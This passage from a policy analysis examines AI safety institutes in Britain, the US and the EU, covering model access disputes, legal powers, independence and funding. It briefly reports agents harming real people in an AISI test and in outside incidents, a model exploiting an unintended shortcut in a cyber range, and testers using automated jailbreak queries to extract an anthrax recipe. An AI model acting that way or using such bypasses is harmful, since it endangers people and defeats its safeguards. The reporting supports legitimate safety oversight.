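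A likely explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

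Access returned in October. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted at least 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan said AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models", but it is unclear whether that includes Mythos 5.1.

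The American explanation is hard to reconcile with earlier events. The official told Politico that US review came first for every new frontier model, but AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, yet AISI could test it. Perhaps the US government had finished reviewing those two models in time but had not finished reviewing Mythos 5.1. It may also have adopted the policy only in September and described it as older than it was.

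### Would a British law have helped?

The dispute shows that AISI can lose early access to an important model without anyone breaking the law. Narayan seemed to accept this. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

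It is weaker evidence that developers are unwilling to cooperate. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the companies as forced to choose between withholding their models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. Diplomacy also solved the problem within weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law.

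The interruption was still harmful, even though no British organisation could use Mythos 5.1. AISI's tests of the leading models help British hospitals and banks prepare for downloadable models with the same abilities. If the tests start late, those organisations have less time to prepare.

A British statute would have had the most effect against a request with no legal force. Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to share the model, and the US government would then have had to decide whether to issue an order. Anthropic might still have complied with the request, because the US had already shown in June that it was willing to restrict the company's exports.

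A British law would probably have failed against a formal export ban. Anthropic would have had to break one country's law, and as an American company with most of its staff and computers in the United States, it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. Britain could have fined the company's British business or kept its products off the British market, but neither would have given AISI the model.

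The wording of the statute would have mattered too. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, the obvious way to bind a foreign developer, would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there. A law could instead require access to every new frontier model from any company that does business in Britain, but that would assert much more authority over foreign companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory powers of access, but acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

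Britain may therefore need bargaining power as well as a law. Narayan set out a plan in evidence to the same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He wanted the country to secure enough of the foreign technology it needs, buy from more suppliers, and build its own strengths in selected areas, including trust and safety. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, summed up the last step as becoming indispensable. AISI's testing could be part of that, because a developer that values the results has a reason to argue in Washington for British access.

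A statute would be more useful for dealing with developers that have no close relationship with AISI. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan said in July that AISI received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not mention Meta or xAI. An MP had asked about those two by name in January. In a written answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government did not give a running commentary on which models it was testing. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which developers are refusing access.

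### A ladder of powers

A legislature can give an institute increasingly intrusive powers. At the weakest level, the institute can only ask for access. The law may go further and let it demand information, such as a developer's own test results, or access to the model itself. It may also let the institute publish its findings and, at the strongest level, delay a release and impose fines. Britain and the United States have kept to the weaker powers, while the EU has given its AI Office most of them.

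| Power | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information | No | No | Yes (Article 91) |
| Demand access to a model | No | No | Yes (Article 92) |
| Publish | Publishes many results, but no full list of models tested | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 | Keeps a public list of the riskiest models; confidentiality rules limit the rest |
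| Delay or withdraw a model | No | No | Yes, in some circumstances (Article 93) |
| Impose fines | No | No | Yes (Article 101) |

The European powers come from the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission acts through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the office can require a developer to supply documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The developer may have to provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source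 code.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also restrict the supply of the model or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading information, as well as for breaking the Act's main rules.

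These powers are strong, but the Act does not require the AI Office to test or approve a model before release. The Act's duties apply only to models on the EU market, so the EU would probably have had no more right than Britain to demand access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

Fines are the strongest power, but the weaker powers depend on them. If a developer can ignore a demand for information without penalty, compliance is voluntary. A legislature that wants to compel access should therefore penalize refusal, even if it never lets the institute judge whether a model is safe enough to sell.

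The right to publish is easier to grant because it needs no new power over companies. AISI could keep a public register of the frontier models it asked to test, showing when it received each one and whether the model's safeguards were on. The register would not have forced Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1, but the public would have known about the refusal without waiting for the Financial Times to report it. Some developers might object that the register would reveal unreleased products, so AISI could add each entry on the day of release.

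Legal powers are only part of an institute's influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that neither AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, can regulate, but that AISI appears to have more influence across government because it feeds its findings into the work of regulators and other agencies. A government can also have powers that its institute lacks. The US restricted exports of Mythos 5 without giving CAISI any right to block a release, and in October the White House's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Bills in Congress would establish CAISI in law.

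### Mandatory testing without the power to block

Several proposals would make testing compulsory in the United States. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), the framework that Khan reviewed, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the federal centre, then called CAISI, before public release. The centre would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The requirement would start only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity.

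The centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the centre's findings and explain how it had responded. The law would also set the centre a deadline. If the centre missed it because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

These rules would still end developers' ability to decline an evaluation, and a company that released a model against the centre's advice would have to defend that choice in public. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. If agencies applied that ban strictly, a developer that went ahead after a missed deadline would lose government customers until the tests were finished, so it might decide to wait.

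The deadline is the weakest part of the plan. Khan points out that the requirement binds developers only as far as the centre can keep up with them. Suppose the law allowed 30 days and the centre had enough staff for only one full evaluation at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within two days of each other, so one of those models could lawfully have been released untested. Congress could also weaken the requirement by cutting the centre's budget, without amending the law.

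OpenAI's concern is reasonable, though, because without a deadline an understaffed centre could hold up a useful product for months, including one that defenders need to repair their software. A better rule would count the time only from when the evaluators had working access to the final version, with the safeguards switched off where necessary. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by answering slowly. The centre could also have one extension if it published its reasons.

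Khan's other main worry is that the country could lose state laws before their federal replacements are ready. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could cancel those laws with a single vote, but the centre would need years to develop the tests, definitions and standards to replace them. In the meantime, the country could have less regulation than before. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

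The plan also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which exposed gaps in it. Pre-release testing comes too late when agents cause harm during a developer's own experiments, as happened in that attack and in the breach of the Australian Medicare site. OpenAI's proposed duty to report critical incidents covers deployed models. The plan does provide for periodic assessments of powerful systems that companies use internally, but private assessors would carry them out.

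Any compulsory test also needs a definition of what the developer must submit. As eWeek notes, this could be the model alone or an agent with tools, network access and permission to act. A model that can only answer questions poses very different risks from the same model with a command line and an internet connection. Evaluators may miss the product people use if the law covers only the model, but they could never finish testing if it covered every new combination of model and tools.

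Eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Anthropic published a stricter framework modelled on the US air safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Under it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

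Neither company is a neutral adviser. A large developer can afford compulsory tests more easily than a start-up, and Khan warns that the requirements could act as a tollbooth for companies trying to reach the frontier. OpenAI would also keep the final decision on its own products. Still, two leading competitors have now accepted in writing that the government should test their models before release, so legislators can focus on who should decide what happens after a bad result.

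To block a model's release, a regulator needs to know what counts as a failure. AISI's tests produce findings such as three successful attacks in ten attempts, and there is no agreed threshold for how many is too many. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of accident records and fairly stable designs, while AISI found that a model's abilities can jump between versions. Until tests improve, a power to delay a release for a few weeks is easier to defend than a power to ban it. A delay gives the developer and the government time to reduce any danger the evaluators have correctly identified, and the developer loses only those weeks if the evaluators are wrong.

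### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The AI Office combines evaluation and enforcement. The British committee recommends separating them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks are acceptable.

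The argument for a single body that both evaluates and regulates models is that findings need to be enforceable. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. Evaluators who could also order a delay would not have to persuade another agency first. They would also understand the limits of their own results, whereas a regulator who reads only a summary might treat three successes in ten as a precise measurement.

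A single body may also be easier to hold to account, since it cannot blame a partner when nobody acts on a warning. Accountability is already a concern at AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. But Parliament could solve that problem by placing a reporting duty on AISI, without making it a regulator.

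The case for separating an institute from the regulator depends mainly on candour. Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, explained in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute tells developers about the flaws it finds, and they try to fix them and report back. Developers also switch off their classifiers for AISI. If AISI could fine them, they might send lawyers to meetings, answer only the exact question, and keep unfinished work to themselves. Interest groups made a similar argument when Germany chose a non-regulatory institute.

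This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Most of the evidence comes from institutes and companies that benefit from the present arrangement, and companies are not always candid under it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI an explanation. The AI Office will provide a useful comparison, but it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

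A better reason for separation may be AISI's own accident in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. A regulator might well want to investigate an incident like that. If AISI were the regulator, it would have to investigate itself, while asking developers to accept its judgement of their mistakes.

American aviation shows that regulation and investigation can be separate. The Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. But an AI institute that works beside a regulator will not automatically keep developers' trust. If it passes everything it learns to the regulator, developers have the same reasons to withhold information as they would if the institute were the regulator.

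The law would therefore need to specify what AISI must report to the regulator. It could require AISI to report any danger above a set severity immediately, and give developers a fixed period to repair lesser flaws before AISI reports them. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to question AISI's conclusions, which makes two bodies more expensive than one. On balance, separate bodies look better for Britain, which already has a trusted tester and would have to build a regulator anyway. A country starting from nothing, with few specialists, might reasonably put testing and regulation in one organisation and keep the teams apart.

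### Britain still has no frontier AI law

In early December 2026, AISI's access to models was still voluntary, and the government had only talked about legislation. In July, Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. In the autumn, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also gives AISI no right to see a model trained in California.

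The committee published its report on 18 November and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced his own measures in a statement twelve days later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them, including a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of his principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its answer on the proposed bill should come around mid-January 2027.

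## From whom must an institute be independent, and how is that secured?

Companies, ministers and foreign governments can all put pressure on an AI safety institute, even one with strong legal powers. A developer may want a more positive report before a launch. A minister may want good news about an industry the government is trying to attract, and a foreign government may want to keep its companies' newest models in the country. An institute is independent to the extent that none of them can decide what it tests, what it concludes or what it tells the public.

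### The channels of pressure

| Channel | Developers | The government of the day | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can refuse a model or limit what testers see | Can decide which models the institute tests | Can ask or order their companies to withhold models |
| Funding | Can lobby over the budget or offer free computing | Proposes or sets the budget | Can end joint projects that save the institute money |
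| Appointments | Employ many of the qualified candidates | Chooses and dismisses the head | Have little direct influence |
| Publication | Can make secrecy a condition of access | Can delay, edit or stop reports | Can restrict the use of secrets they have shared |
| Future jobs | Can hire evaluators later, at higher pay | Can offer promotion | Have little direct influence |

Where testing is voluntary, developers influence evaluators most strongly through control of access to their models. An evaluator who expects a company to withhold its next model after a harsh report has a reason to soften the wording, even if the company never makes a threat. Developers can also gain influence by lobbying on an institute's behalf. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre, now called CAISSI, more money and support. More money would probably improve the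 tests, but a centre that owes part of its budget to a developer's lobbying may not want to lose that developer's support.

CAISI's mandate also makes independence harder. NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government, and tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that defends American companies abroad will find it awkward to publish evidence that a foreign regulator could use against them.

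Governments may want an institute to be too gentle with the industry or too hard on one company. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that CAISSI's findings could be softened to please technology companies. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department, which CAISSI is part of, restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* links the restrictions to a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that anyone asked CAISSI to find fault with Anthropic, but CAISSI would have found it hard to refuse.

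Other states pressure an institute mainly by restricting its access to models. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, and a fixed term for AISI's head would not have helped. A government that relies on American evaluations instead of doing its own is even more exposed, because it loses them whenever Washington stops publishing them.

Reducing one kind of dependence can increase another. Public money frees an institute from depending on AI companies but gives ministers control of its budget. A levy on those companies would reduce that control, provided the law fixed the amount in advance so that no company could withhold payment after a critical report.

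### What happened to the American centre

Congress has never passed a law establishing the American institute. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it in NIST. Any president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. Two months later, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) described the institute as temporary and urged Congress to make it permanent.

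By then the institute had published results that developers might not have liked, even though they gave it access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. That November, it reported that publicly available jailbreaks could bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, 13 days after the full version came out.

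In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI at Trump's direction. In its announcement, the department complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models.

Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Post relied on unnamed sources, according to the Russian news site CNews. The Associated Press also reports that Burns was fired within days but gives no reason, so his quick departure is better established than the motive for it.

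Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, succeeded Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, would take over as acting director. In November, the centre still had no permanent head.

In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre had assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and it later issued guidance on preparing for incidents. But in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest evaluation on its main page, which showed no report on the American models released since.

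In October, the centre became CAISSI, and Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official among the members. On 12 October, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had made the September request about AISI.

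The Information's sources were a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official, both unnamed. The Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press (AP) reported, citing two unnamed former government officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

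The two reports appear to rest on different sources, which makes White House involvement more credible, but neither describes the White House changing or suppressing a finding. If Lutnick did invite the two officials around April, they had a say in the centre before its reports stopped. That timing suggests a link, but the centre also lost two directors in those months and had a budget of only $10 million, and either could explain a drop in output.

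### The case for being close to the president

The Associated Press reports that some people think moving CAISSI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI.

A White House decision in July supports this view. CNews, citing CNBC, reports that the White House ordered a new programme to oversee AI safety, which included the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security but left out the centre. The government's own AI testers therefore had no formal role in it. An institute's freedom to speak achieves little if decision-makers don't listen to it.

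The British institute, AISI, has also benefited from access to the top of government. Its results on GPT-6.2 Astra went to the prime minister first, but AISI still published them. A centre can brief the president without taking instructions from his staff, but the administration has not said whether the White House may block CAISSI's reports or only read them before publication.

Closeness could also make publication less likely. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The hoped-for money is also uncertain, because Congress has to approve any budget increase a president requests.

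### Safeguards and what they would have changed

An institute with a statutory footing has its existence, duties and powers set by an act of the legislature, so a minister cannot change them alone. The American centre has had three names in three years, and Congress voted on none of them. A statute could have required the administration to win a vote before changing the centre's mandate, but it would not have ensured that the centre had a director or kept publishing reports.

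A fixed term protects the director if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. If the law had allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, past employment at Anthropic would not have been sufficient grounds. A term that runs past the next election also makes it harder for a new government to install its own candidate.

Burns's previous job still raised a fair question, since the director of a testing centre should not favour a former employer. Conflict-of-interest rules could deal with that without a dismissal. They would require the director to sell any shares in AI developers, leave decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy for a year or two, and wait a set period after leaving before joining a developer. The government should write such rules before it hires anyone and apply them to people from every company. Banning everyone who has worked for a leading developer would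 exclude many of those who best understand the models. Waiting periods will also deter some good candidates who want to return to industry soon. Brookings' call for experts who are well paid as well as nonpartisan is partly about independence, since a well-paid evaluator has less reason to please a future employer.

Multi-year funding makes it harder for a government to punish an institute in the next budget, but only if the money has been committed. Congress usually authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, often for a single year, so a programme authorised until 2032 can still lose its funding in 2028.

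Publishing works best as a duty, because an institute that is only permitted to publish can stop without breaking any rule. The law could require it to release each evaluation within 60 days of a model's launch, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Ministers who wanted to withhold more would have to give their reasons to a legislative committee, in confidence if necessary. This safeguard would probably have made the most difference to CAISSI in 2026. Congress would not have had to ask whether the reports had stopped, and any pressure on the findings would have been easier to notice.

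An institute that reports regularly to the legislature can take its complaints there. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part definition of accountability: others can see what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify its conduct, and the forum can impose consequences. An annual report provides only the first. Legislators also need to be able to question the director in person, without a minister editing the answers, and to act on what they hear. These hearings also let them challenge the institute for poor work, which matters more once its director is hard to dismiss.

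### The House bill

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the American centre in law. He had tried to establish and fund it through a spending bill in 2024. The new bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

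Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later. The debate, as Roll Call describes it, covered money and staff but not protecting the director or requiring publication.

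The bill does not appear to have formally advanced since the committee vote. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Obernolte will need them to bring it to a vote. His draft with Lori Trahan would also have put the centre into law, but tied it to the much more disputed suspension of state AI rules. The separate bill has the advantage that Republicans and Democrats on the committee have already agreed to it.

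### What the Supreme Court allows

For most of the past century, Congress protected the heads of independent agencies with fixed terms and limits on dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, is the best-known example. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He said keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

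One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it on his behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

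The effect of *Trump v. Slaughter* on an AI institute depends on the institute's powers. The majority relied on the FTC's authority to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in court. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's broader statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An institute that could fine developers or delay their releases would almost certainly be exercising executive power. Congress could create such an institute, but probably could not stop a president from dismissing its head.

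The head of an institute that only tests models and reports on them has a better chance of being protected from dismissal. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power and did not rule on any such body, but it cited an older case that distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. CAISI would be a weak test case, because it also negotiates agreements with companies and represents American interests abroad. In the United States, this is another reason to separate the tester from the regulator, since giving the tester enforcement powers would probably remove any protection its head has from dismissal.

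Congress might also protect a director who ranks below the head of a department. Earlier decisions let Congress limit the grounds for removing some of these "inferior officers", but the Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* did not settle whether it still can. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the ruling's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If lower courts read it that way, the evaluators who write CAISSI's findings could lose protection along with the director.

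On the same day, the court ruled against the administration's attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The justices have treated the Fed as a possible exception because it resembles the national banks of the early republic. An AI safety institute founded in the 2020s cannot claim a similar history.

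The majority also argued that if a president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame when it uses its power badly, whereas an agency outside the president's control may end up serving members of Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created such agencies so that nonpartisan experts could make technical decisions. The majority's concern is serious when an agency can fine companies or block products, but it applies less well to measurement. A president can reject an institute's advice and answer to voters for the result, but voters can judge that choice only if they know what the institute found.

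The earlier decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), concerns the courts' relationship with agencies rather than the president's. Since 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress required developers to give an institute access to every "frontier model", and a company claimed that this did not include an agent with tools, the institute's view might persuade a judge but would not bind one. Judges must still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as the results of the institute's experiments. Congress can reduce the problem by defining its terms or expressly leaving a decision to the institute.

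The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) concludes that *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent federal agencies. It proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. The conclusion about oversight is convincing for a regulator, but *Loper Bright* changes very little for an institute that tests models by agreement and publishes the results, and the effect of *Slaughter* on such an institute is still uncertain.

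Congress can also protect an institute's independence without limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of appointees, setting a minimum number of members before a commission can act, and requiring more than a simple majority for decisions. Senate approval would make it harder for a president to replace an institute's head with a loyalist, but the president could still leave an acting director in the post, as has happened at CAISI since July. The minimum membership rule would also prevent a commission from acting at all if it had too many vacancies.

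The institute would be more independent in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The president could not then dismiss its head. However, the institute could not enforce the law against developers, and it might find it harder to get classified information about weapons from the departments that hold it.

### AISI's place in the British government

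Britain set up AISI inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the AI minister was still answerable for it in October 2026. No act of Parliament defines its duties or protects its head, so Peter Kyle could change its name and mandate in February 2025 without legislation.

| | CAISSI | AISI | FTC | UK Comptroller and Auditor General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Act of Congress | Acts of Parliament |
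| Who changed or can change its mandate | Commerce secretary | Technology secretary | Congress | Parliament |
| Term of its head or members | None set by statute | None set by statute | Seven years | Ten years, once only |
| Protection from dismissal | None of its own | None of its own | Dismissal only for cause, until June 2026 | Removal only if both Houses of Parliament request it |

AISI has about as little formal protection as CAISSI, but it has been much steadier in practice. It has survived a change of governing party, and in 2026 it published unflattering results about leading American models and a report on its own accident. This may be partly because the British civil service code requires political impartiality and civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes. AISI has also been useful to ministers, who can cite its work when they claim that Britain leads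 on AI safety. Neither would protect it much from a minister embarrassed by its reports, who could cut its budget or tell it to stop publishing without asking Parliament.

Parliament could give AISI stronger protection than Congress can probably give an American regulator, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. It already gives strong protection to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office, checks government spending and serves a single ten-year term. Parliament could write similar rules into the AI Safety and Security Bill that the Commons business committee has requested, though ten years would be a long time to leave one person in charge of testing a technology that changes this quickly. A single six-year term would still outlast the Parliament that approved the appointment.

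## How many staff and how much money does the work take?

Legal powers and a secure director are of little use to an institute with too few specialists to test the models it receives. Britain's AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, gets $10 million a year from Congress and had 20 to 30 employees in March 2026. A rough calculation suggests that a team of that size could not thoroughly test every major model released in a year, even if it did nothing else.

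### What each institute has

Published figures are hard to compare because some cover one year, some cover several, and others cover only setup costs. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Mint reports that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. In May 2026, The New York Times put the institute's total backing at £360 million, which probably includes money from before 2025.

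In October, the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Adding this to the £240 million gives £360 million, which matches The New York Times's total only by coincidence, since the newspaper published its figure five months earlier. The Treasury did not say how long the new money should last. If AISI spends it on top of its present budget, it will have £106 million a year over three years or £90 million a year over five.

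In the United States, Congress provided $10 million for CAISI in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Mahmood (2026) gives a matching total of $30 million in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years.

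The loan explains why comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money as the American centre. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million, which is nearly nine times the American budget without the loan ($10 million) and about six times the budget with it ($15 million).

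| Institute | Money per year | Other totals | Staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £66 million (June 2026) | £240 million in 2025; a further £120 million in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| US: CAISSI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan (2026) | $30 million for fiscal years 2024–2026 | 20–30 full-time employees (March 2026) | Comes out of its own budget |
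| Australia: AI Safety Institute | About A$7.5 million | A$29.9 million over four years from 2026 | – | – |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | About C$10 million | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | – | – |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Unclear (2024) | Unclear (2024) | – | – |
| EU: AI Office | – | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | – | – |

The Canadian, Japanese and European entries come from CFG's 2024 comparison, so they describe how these bodies started and may be out of date. The European budget also had to cover regulation. The £1.5 billion of computing power belongs to a national programme that AISI shares with other researchers. AISI's staff figure leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, so The New York Times's estimate of roughly 100 employees is probably too low.

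Some of the difference in money shows in the results. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. But companies choose what to include in these documents, and may have left out problems that the centre found.

### The skills a testing team needs

The New York Times describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe. A machine learning engineer can write such an algorithm, but the team needs a biologist to judge whether the recipe would work. Without one, they might raise the alarm over nonsense or overlook a method that would kill people. They likewise need a chemist to judge instructions for making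 chemical weapons.

Cyber tests need people who can build a realistic network and recognise when a model has found an unintended shortcut, as happened with the router in AISI's Zero Energy range. Statisticians work out how many runs the team needs. Without statistical training, a reader might have concluded from ten runs that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as good as the old one. Policy staff find out which minister or agency needs a result and explain it to them.

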